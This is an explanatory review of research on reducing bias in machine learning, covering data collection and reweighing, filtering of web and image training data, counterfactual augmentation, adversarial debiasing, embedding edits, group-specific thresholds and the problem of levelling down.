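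One way to predict which records would help was to train a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more easily the classifier could distinguish them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, but it was still useful for choosing records. At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

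The same strategy had inconsistent effects on the gap between groups. At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals cut the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups from 33 points to 5. At another, it increased the difference from 20 points to 45. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the inconsistency, and they are probably right. The second hospital had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a random test set of 400 would include about seven.

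In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) looked more closely at groups in the same 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. Averaged across hospitals, the best choice of added data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Adding data with more patients from a group, or a higher proportion of them, didn't reliably improve accuracy for that group, and neither did choosing similar patients.

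Accuracy did improve when the added data brought the model's predicted death rate for a group closer to the true rate. This link is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts ten deaths too many must make at least ten mistakes. It is also hard for a hospital to use in advance, because it must obtain some of the new records and train a model on them before it can check whether the predicted rate moves closer. Small samples are also a problem. In a second dataset, from a Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to the training data for a model of urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent group included only 17 Black patients.

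Data from other sources can also make medical imaging models perform worse. In a collection of skin photographs that Rolf and colleagues examined, 44% of the training images came from one study in which every lesion was benign. When they left that study out of training, AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

One explanation is that a model learns to recognise the source of an image instead of the disease. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a dataset that combined photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic's pictures often included rulers, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. To catch such shortcuts before training, a team from the US Food and Drug Administration and Johns Hopkins University built a program called G-AUDIT. In one image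 collection, it rated the pictures' dimensions and year of collection as the greatest risks.

### When balance makes little difference

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether collecting equal numbers of men and women for every label prevents shortcuts in models that name the objects or activities in photographs. They trained a second program to guess from a model's answers whether the picture showed a man or a woman. They trained another to guess from the correct labels, after adding enough random mistakes to make the labels only as accurate as the model. They measured bias amplification as the difference between the two programs' success rates.

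In the object collection, balancing lowered the success rate for guessing gender from the model's answers from 70.5% to 63.2%. But guessing gender from the labels also became harder, so the difference between the two success rates stayed at about 10 points. In the activity collection, the difference rose from 20.5 points to 21.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use features of the images that nobody labelled. For example, if children often appear in cooking pictures, a model may associate children with cooking. Since children appear more often with women, the model will then label too many women as cooking, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

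Wang and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pictures, which cut the object collection from 22,826 training images to 6,156 and made the model less accurate, so their experiment doesn't show what collecting new pictures would achieve. But if they are right about the children, new pictures would have the same problem unless the collector also balanced everything else in them.

In other cases, a group's share of the data hardly matters because the model already treats the groups alike. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its training data included any. The skin model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one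 source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's initial accuracy on it consistently predicted whether a larger share would help.

A better predictor was how far apart the model placed the groups. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its decision. Alloula and colleagues compared these lists for people from different groups with the same diagnosis, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). They proved that if this distance is at most ε, then two models that make their decisions from the same lists, but trained on different mixes of groups, must satisfy

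difference in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

So if the distance is small, changing the mix can do little for one group in particular.

Alloula and colleagues then applied this to two large radiology models. Gender, age and ethnicity separated the images less than the type of X-ray and the angle of view did. As predicted, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or view raised average accuracy across groups by two or three points. The result is useful for anyone planning a medical dataset, because the separation is easy to measure in an existing model. But the researchers only changed the mix within a fixed total and didn't test whether a larger dataset would help. They also warn that people could misuse the result to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups.

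### Is collection worth its cost?

A developer can estimate the value of new data from the data already in hand. Chen and colleagues' method is to train the model on samples of increasing size, plot each group's error against the number of examples from that group, and fit a learning curve of the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

If the error for the worse-served group is still falling steeply as training data is added, more examples should help. If it has flattened well above the other group's error, the developer should try a more flexible model first, because the remaining error, δ, includes statistical bias as well as noise. If that doesn't help, new variables are the likely remedy.

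In the worked example, a model trained on 250 examples from group B would have an error of 14.3%, and one trained on all 1,000 would have an error of 11.2%. When error above the floor falls in proportion to 1/√n, quadrupling the data halves it. The extra 750 examples remove about three points of error, so unlimited further data could remove only about three more, down to a floor of about 8%.

The developer can then compare prices. At the $10.75 per image that Sony paid for FHIBE, 9,000 more images would cost $96,750 and reduce B's error by 2.2 points. The first 3,000 would cost $32,250 and provide 1.6 of those points. The other 6,000 would cost $64,500 and provide only 0.6, so a new variable, such as a laboratory test, would be a better purchase than those images if it lowered the floor by two points for less money.

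Real curves are much noisier. With 1,000 test examples, an error rate of 11% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, nearly as large as the benefit of those 9,000 images. Results also vary between training runs. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on different samples of the COMPAS reoffending data, and the models' predictions split almost evenly for nearly a quarter of the people tested. A developer should therefore average many runs at each dataset size before trusting a curve.

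Forecasts far beyond the existing data are especially unreliable. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used them to choose the best mix of two genres for a larger dataset. On average, the chosen mix served the worse-off genre better than equal or proportional sampling did. But when they planned a dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten trials.

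A learning curve also can't reveal a bad label, such as cost in the health algorithm, because it measures error against the labels the developer already has.

If the labels are sound and the curve looks promising, the developer can buy a small batch from the intended source and retrain the model. If B's error falls roughly as predicted, buying more makes sense. If it doesn't, the new examples may differ too much from the people the model will serve, and buying thousands more from the same source would waste money.

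## What happens when existing data is filtered or rebalanced?

Buying new data is often too expensive or impossible, so developers usually adjust the data they already have. They can change how much each example counts, copy or drop examples, filter out unwanted ones, or add altered copies.

### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing makes some examples count for more than others during training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe it as a remedy for records produced by a biased process, such as an employment bureau's files from years in which companies favoured white men for senior posts. Each example gets the weight

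w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of group and outcome would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up.

In an example from Kamiran and Calders, an employer accepted four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants. Men were 50% of the applicants and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted men would make up 30% of the data if gender made no difference. They actually make up 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

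| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted women | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

Three of five men and three of five women now count as accepted, although nobody's label has changed.

For training methods that can't use weights, resampling achieves the same balance by changing the number of examples to match the last column. The developer drops one accepted man and one rejected woman, then copies the rejected man and one of the accepted women. The simplest version picks these people at random. In preferential sampling, a preliminary model scores everyone, and the developer copies or drops the people closest to the border between acceptance and rejection. Kamiran and Calders found that preferential sampling reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

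*fairmodels* (2021), which describes a software tool that includes both methods, notes that they aim at demographic parity. That aim is sensible if the employer accepted fewer women because of prejudice, but if the labels are accurate and the groups really differ, reweighing teaches the model something false.

### When reweighing harms a small group

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested reweighing in 3,000 simulations, each with 10,000 people and accurate labels. In one scenario, a minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition the model was meant to detect, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighing narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. But about three-quarters of this reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, where the miss rate rose from 30.7%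 to 36.8%. That is 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

The cost falls on small groups for a mathematical reason. If p is the share of people with the condition, reweighing shifts a group's predicted log-odds by

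ln(p_all / (1 − p_all)) − ln(p_group / (1 − p_group))

This holds for logistic regression, a standard statistical model, when group membership is one of the inputs. In the scenario above, p_all is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%, and the minority's shift is −0.26. The majority dominates the overall average, so its predictions hardly move. When Ionescu and colleagues gave the majority the higher rate instead, its shift was only −0.07. Its miss rate rose by two points, while the minority's fell by 11.

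Whether reweighing helps therefore depends on whether the recorded difference between groups is real, which the dataset may not reveal. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If doctors screen women from minority groups less often, the records will understate how many are ill, and reweighing may correct part of the error. If the records are right and these women are ill more often, reweighing will cause the model to miss more of them. The simulations are too simple to show how large the harm would be in a real hospital, but they show that developers should check each group's error rates before and after reweighing.

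### A word list and 30 million missing documents

Developers of language models filter web text to remove spam, pornography and abuse. One simple method is to discard every page that contains a word on a list. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of web text used to train models such as T5, was filtered this way, with a list originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

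Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that had gone through every cleaning step except the word-list filter. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, and about a fifth of the text. When the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

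They then used software to estimate which variety of English each document was written in.

| Variety of English | Share of documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was material the list was meant to catch, but the filter also discarded a lot of ordinary writing about gay people.

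The word list doesn't explain most of the scarcity of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up only 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the word list was applied. Either the web pages contained little of it, or other filters had already removed it. The software used to identify the dialect may also have missed some, because it was trained on tweets, which are written differently from web pages.

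Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter data at all. They expect models trained on the filtered data to work badly on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models with and without the filter.

Choosing which websites to include is another way to filter data. In C4 as a whole, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The difference was smaller in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A developer could reduce one bias by choosing websites this way, but Dodge and colleagues doubt that it could control many biases at once.

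### How a filter removed women from DALL·E 2's data

A classifier can judge a whole picture or document instead of looking for single words, but it can still create bias. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures before training its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a test in which the company trained one model on all the pictures and another on the filtered ones. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first model produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

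OpenAI's filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the original pictures may have sexualised women more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering may also have been biased. It had set the classifiers to catch nearly every forbidden picture, even if they also discarded many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the pictures they removed didn't violate the rules.

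OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the pictures that remained. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. Real pictures don't come in such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used

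weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier assigns an 80% probability that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would recognise broad types of picture rather than relearn the filter.

With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI reports that the generated pictures also became much more like those of the unfiltered model, but gives no figures.

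OpenAI could make this correction because it still had the unfiltered dataset as a target. The correction restored that dataset's balance, including its surplus of male chief executives. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a separate downstream fix for prompts such as "firefighter" that mention neither race nor gender. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the most graphic material, partly to keep more pictures of women. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the new model's output was still skewed and that, by default, it tended to show people who looked white, young and female.

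### Balancing captioned images

The audit of LAION-400M found that gender associations in CLIP closely follow those in its training data, but Girrbach and colleagues didn't retrain CLIP on altered data. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues had already tested the effect of altering data from another web collection by training more than 150 models, most of them versions of CLIP.

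The algorithm sets the probability that each captioned image stays in the dataset, so that men and women appear equally often and gender is no longer correlated with occupation. It kept about 90% of the data. The researchers then measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias was the model's tendency to choose "man" over "woman" for pictures with no basis for choosing either. Association bias was its tendency to link occupations with one gender.

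Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias, but the effects didn't last equally well. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched some models from balanced to original data during training, and others from original to balanced. Representation bias depended mainly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. A short period of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore remove it, but more training on ordinary data will bring it back. Association bias changed gradually with the amount of training on balanced data, whether that came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

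Indirect associations were another problem. A model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other pictures link machines with men. When the researchers also removed the correlation between gender and words such as "computer" and "briefcase", representation bias often fell further, but association bias was worse than with simple balancing. They think the algorithm had too many requirements to satisfy at once.

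Models trained on the balanced data were better at naming objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. The balancing algorithm had removed many pictures of people. That hardly matters when the test is about objects, but people appear in more than 40% of the pictures in COCO, one of the caption tests.

This loss disappeared in a larger test with SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, after the researchers discarded images whose captions matched them poorly. Balancing then raised accuracy in naming objects from 77.0% to 77.5%, and success in finding the right caption from 86.0% to 87.1%. To measure bias, they gave the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which showed, for example, a nurse. On three sets of photographs, balancing reduced the gap between the genders for the most biased occupation by 12–28%, from 28–39 percentage points to 20–34. This is good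 causal evidence that balancing reduces bias but leaves most of the worst biases in place. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine balancing with changes to training and to the finished model.

### Swapping the words for groups

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the text itself. A program finds a sentence such as "He is a software developer" and writes "She is a software developer". The two-sided version keeps both sentences, so both genders appear equally often in the same contexts. The one-sided version replaces the old sentence, usually to increase mentions of the rarer group, so the dataset stays the same size.

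Swapping the group terms in training data can make a model react less to those terms, but it doesn't always make the model's error rates more equal across groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of reducing bias in BERT, an older language model, trained to detect hate speech. After training on data augmented with swapped terms, replacing the racial terms in a comment changed the model's confidence 84% less than before. But the gap between the rates at which it missed hate speech in comments mentioning Black and white people grew from 10 percentage points to 18, while the corresponding gap for gender shrank. One likely reason for the mixed results is that real comments about two groups differ in more than the group's name, and swapping names leaves those other differences in place.

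### The Fraunhofer pipeline

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, December 2025) is an unusually thorough test of cleaned text. The researchers, led by the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, built a system with four components and applied it to Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) from websites, news and Wikipedia.

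The system starts with lists of words that clearly refer to a group. GPT-4.1 generated candidate words. A person then checked them and, for example, rejected "manager" as a male word because it can refer to anyone. The final gender list had 142 pairs.

The next component counts these words and calculates a representation score

DR = ½ × Σ |group's share of the words − 1/M|

where M is the number of groups. A score of 0 means that all groups appear equally often. Small Heap contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, shares of 71.6% and 28.4%, so its score for gender was ½ × (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216.

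Another component looks for stereotypes. One language model flags sentences that may contain them, and a larger one identifies features such as how sweeping the claim is. A formula turns these features into a score, and the system deletes sentences that score above a threshold. It matched human judgements on about 80% of 134 difficult sentences, and it deleted 13,452 sentences about gender from Small Heap.

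The last component is one-sided counterfactual augmentation, which has two versions. The basic version swaps words in half of the eligible sentences. The careful version skips sentences about history or politics, usually has a language model choose a fitting replacement, and checks the result for grammatical and factual errors. The table shows how each version changed the representation score. Its last column is the share of 100 sentences that a human judge thought the system handled correctly, either by making a good swap or by rightly leaving the sentence alone.

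| Attribute | Version | Score before | Score after | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Basic | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Basic | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Basic | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

The careful version worked well for gender, cutting the imbalance by 63%. For age and religion, the researchers couldn't balance the data and keep the sentences sensible. English marks gender in pronouns even when it is irrelevant, so "she would review the code" can easily become "he would review the code". Writers seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters, so changing it often makes the sentence false.

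### Did cleaner data produce fairer models?

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three language models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the data they had cleaned for gender bias. Most earlier studies compared the model fine-tuned on cleaned data with just the original model. Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on uncleaned text from Small Heap as a control. The following results are for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the careful version of augmentation.

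| Bias test | Ideal score | Original model | Fine-tuned on uncleaned data | Fine-tuned on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |

Fine-tuning on the cleaned data seems to have improved the original model's results on all four tests, but fine-tuning on the uncleaned data helped more on three of them, so the improvement probably came from fine-tuning itself. Results for the smaller models were equally inconsistent, with cleaning helping the 1-billion-parameter model on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ but not on the other two tests. Any fine-tuning might have produced the gains that researchers attributed to debiasing in earlier studies without this control.

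Cleaning the data didn't cause the loss of general ability, either. Llama 3.1 8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 60% to 54% with uncleaned data and to 55% with cleaned data.

The effect was much clearer in a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …" for ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones, 100 times each. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's gendered words that were female, calculated from its representation scores.

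| Model | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 21% |
| Fine-tuned on uncleaned data | 60% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on cleaned data | 74% | 47% |

The cleaned data almost eliminated the bias for male jobs but made the model more stereotyped about female ones. The smallest model overcorrected, using female words 95% of the time for female jobs and 65% of the time for male jobs.

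One explanation Görge and colleagues offer for the inconsistent results is that the fine-tuning data, at 18.7 million tokens, was too small to overcome biases the models had learned from vastly more text in pre-training. This fits the finding in *CLIP the Bias* that associations change only gradually. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the same dataset raised the share of female words for male jobs from 20% to 47%. The researchers didn't train models from scratch on cleaned data, which would be necessary to test the effect of pre-training.

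They also blame the type of adjustment, with better evidence. The system replaced male words with female ones but never the reverse, so it added sentences about female engineers but none about male nurses, and the models changed in the same one-sided way. Deleting stereotypes from a small dataset doesn't help much either, because a model that has already learned a stereotype needs examples that contradict it. An obvious next test would be to add sentences with the words swapped in both directions.

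Their other explanation is that the benchmarks are weak. Bias tests often disagree because they measure different things. HONEST checks for hurtful completions, while CrowS-Pairs measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences. A single average can also hide opposite changes, as it would have for the male and female jobs. This criticism is fair, but the researchers designed the job test themselves, and it measures almost the same thing that their system balanced in the data. Good results on it don't show that the models would treat men and women more equally in other tasks, such as summarising their CVs.

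### What adjustment can't supply

These methods all depend on records that somebody has already made, and counting the same people more heavily tells a model nothing about anyone else. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many equally weighted examples a weighted dataset is worth:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For Kamiran and Calders' ten applicants this is 10²/12.08, or about 8.3. It can never be more than the real number of examples.

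Swapping the words that identify a group in existing sentences adds no new facts about that group. If a program changes "he" to "she" in a soldier's memoir, a model learns that women can be soldiers, which may be useful, but not how women's experience of the army differs from men's.

Rebalancing works worst when a dataset contains very little writing from a group. Dodge and colleagues estimated from the location of web servers that C4 has 0.03% as many pages from Nigeria as from the United States, although Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers. The real share is probably higher, because many Nigerian websites use servers abroad. If the estimate were right, a developer would have to count each Nigerian page more than 300 times to give Nigerian pages a tenth of the total weight of American ones. The model would learn the quirks of those few pages, so a developer who wanted it to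 learn Nigerian English would have to collect more writing by Nigerians.

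## How do downstream fixes work, and what do they cost?

In the tests of balanced and cleaned data, much of the bias remained. Downstream fixes instead change the training objective, what the model has learned, or its decisions.

### Penalties and adversaries

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

loss = average error + λ × gap between groups

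Suppose one hiring model misclassifies 10% of applicants and has a gap of 20 percentage points between men's and women's true-positive rates. Another misclassifies 12% and has a gap of 5 points. With λ set to 0.1, the first model has the lower loss (0.12 against 0.125), but with λ set to 0.2, the second does (0.13 against 0.14). So λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap.

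Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, instead of a formula for the gap. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, used it to predict from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The main model, or predictor, estimated the probability of a high income, and the adversary learned to predict the person's sex from that estimate. Because the goal was equalised odds, the adversary also received the person's true income, so the estimate helped it only if it revealed something about sex that income did not.

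The two models trained together. At each step the adversary adjusted itself to guess better, and the predictor moved against

g_P − (projection of g_P onto g_A) − α × g_A

Here g_P and g_A are the directions in which the predictor's error and the adversary's error, respectively, rise fastest. The middle term keeps updates that improve the predictor from also reducing the adversary's error. The last term raises the adversary's error, and α sets how strongly.

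Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal. The table shows how.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women identified (of 590) | 325 | 327 |
| High-earning men identified (of 3,256) | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| Other women wrongly predicted to earn a lot (of 4,831) | 120 | 313 |
| Other men wrongly predicted to earn a lot (of 7,604) | 697 | 533 |

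The true-positive rates converged because the model missed 222 more high-earning men and identified only two more high-earning women. The false-positive rates converged mainly because it wrongly classified 193 more lower-earning women as high earners. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points for women and 0.5 for men. If a bank used the predictions to grant loans, more women would get them, but nearly all of the additional women would earn less than the bank believed.

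Zhang and colleagues proved that the method achieves equalised odds if both models settle into a stable state, but the proof relies on assumptions that most neural networks don't meet. In practice they had to increase α gradually during training, and they call the method "hard to get right".

### Removing gender from word embeddings

Another approach is to edit what a model has already learned. The classic case involves word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Embeddings trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

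Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined a well-known remedy by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. It finds a "gender direction", g, from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". It then removes that direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition:

new w = w − (w · g) × g

where w is the word's list of numbers and g has length 1. A further step places each neutral word at equal distances from the two words in pairs such as "he" and "she". "Nurse" is then no closer to one than to the other.

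But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The fix removed much the same component from all four words, so the distances between them barely changed. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the fix. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original association for 88.9% of those, down from 98.3%.

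A second method changes the training objective to push gender information into a single number, which developers can then drop. It did no better. The clusters matched for 85.6% of words, and the classifier was correct for 96.5%.

These tests used the most strongly gendered words, so they exaggerate how much gender information remains in the vocabulary as a whole. They also didn't measure decisions. Gonen and Goldberg plausibly suggest that a CV classifier could still learn to prefer men from the remaining patterns, but they didn't build one. Their results refute the idea that a word is free of gender bias once it is equally close to "he" and "she". Deleting one direction from an embedding fails for much the same reason as deleting the column for Indigenous status in the New South Wales reoffending study, because other parts of the data contain the same information.

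### A separate threshold for each group

The third type of fix leaves the model unchanged. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) take a finished model's scores and choose a different threshold for each group.

The developer first calculates each group's true-positive and false-positive rates at every possible threshold and plots them against each other, giving one curve per group. To equalise only true-positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, the developer picks a target rate and finds the threshold that gives each group that rate. The developer then repeats this for other targets and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss.

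Equalised odds is harder because the false-positive rates must match too. A single threshold per group can achieve this only where the groups' curves cross, which may happen only when the firm approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow two thresholds per group. The firm approves everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between, so two people from the same group with the same score can get different decisions. Randomising can worsen a group's results but can't lift them above its own curve, so the least predictable group limits accuracy for everyone.

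Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from loans at a given score if at least 82% of borrowers with that score do not default, and they compared four lending rules across four racial groups.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true-positive rates | 92.8% |
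| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this cost. Under ordinary training, when the model predicts badly for a small group, that group bears the consequences and the lender has little reason to improve the predictions. Equalising the rates makes bad predictions expensive for the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. They recommend thresholds only when better variables and more data are no longer an option. They also note that equalised odds led to more cautious lending, so reliable borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

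Any fault in the labels carries over to the thresholds. The health algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so equalising its errors in predicting cost would have done little about the bias. The method also can't show why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. In one, the score uses a proxy for race, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly affects whether people repay a loan. Many people would object only to the first, but no test based on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish them.

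### Two ways to close the same gap

Suppose a lender's model assesses two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In each group, 500 people would repay a loan ("qualified") and 500 would not. The model approves 400 qualified people in A and 300 in B, so the true-positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60. It also approves 100 unqualified people in A and 50 in B.

One way to equalise the rates is to cancel a quarter of group A's approvals at random. Another is to lower group B's threshold until 100 more qualified people pass, which also lets in some unqualified people (we assume 150).

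| | Before | Cancel A's approvals | Lower B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people approved in A | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Qualified people approved in B | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Unqualified people approved in A | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Unqualified people approved in B | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 450 | 525 | 500 |

Both fixes reduce the gap in true-positive rates from 20 percentage points to zero. Cancelling approvals takes loans away from 100 qualified people without helping anyone in B. Lowering the threshold gives loans to 100 more qualified people but adds 150 false positives. B's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 40%, compared with 20% in A, so the lender still fails equalised odds. Those 150 borrowers may also be harmed, since defaulting on a loan can ruin someone's credit.

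The lender may still prefer to cancel approvals. If it earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $2,000 on a bad one, cancelling costs it $50,000, because it gives up $100,000 from good loans and avoids $50,000 in losses. Lowering the threshold costs it $200,000, because it earns $100,000 from more good loans and loses $300,000 on more bad ones. A regulator who checks only the gap will see no difference between the two fixes.

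### Levelling down

Cancelling group A's approvals is levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, distinguish this from losses necessary to help someone else. If a firm has 50 interview places, for example, it can give one more to a woman only by giving one fewer to a man. Making a hospital's cancer test miss more tumours in one group so that its results match another group's is levelling down, because it helps nobody.

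Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this harms people needlessly and wastes a chance to help the group that was worse off. They blame measures that record only the difference between groups, and they propose a minimum rate for every group instead. With a minimum true-positive rate of 75% in the lending example, the lender would have to approve 375 qualified people in group B and could leave its decisions for group A unchanged. Cancelling approvals would not help it comply. A minimum true-positive rate isn't enough by itself, because a lender could meet it by approving everyone.

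The best evidence that levelling down happens in practice comes from image classifiers. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested penalties, adversarial training and several other methods, including some that adjust the data, on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. They compared each method with the same kind of model trained in the ordinary way and averaged the results over 13 features that a model could look for in a face. The existing methods narrowed the gap between men and women but lowered accuracy for both, including the group the ordinary model served worse. Only the researchers' own methods, which generated additional training pictures, raised accuracy for that group.

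Large neural networks can fit their training pictures almost perfectly. The model then makes almost no errors on those pictures for either group, so a penalty calculated on them has almost no gap to correct. The gap appears on new pictures, where the model generalises better for one group than for the other. A fairness method that adds noise to training can still narrow the gap by pushing the model towards random guessing, which has equal error rates for everyone. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a fix by the accuracy of the worst-served group and gathering more data for that group.

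Results differ for tabular data about people, such as census records. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, including adversarial training and equalised-odds processing, on 44 such tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate rose substantially in 22–88% of tasks, and the privileged group's fell substantially in 25–63%, which is a transfer between groups rather than levelling down. The researchers then applied the most advanced method to the disadvantaged group alone, which resembles lowering only group B's threshold. That group still gained, and the privileged group lost nothing. The overall rate of favourable decisions was only about one percentage point higher than when the method was applied to everyone.

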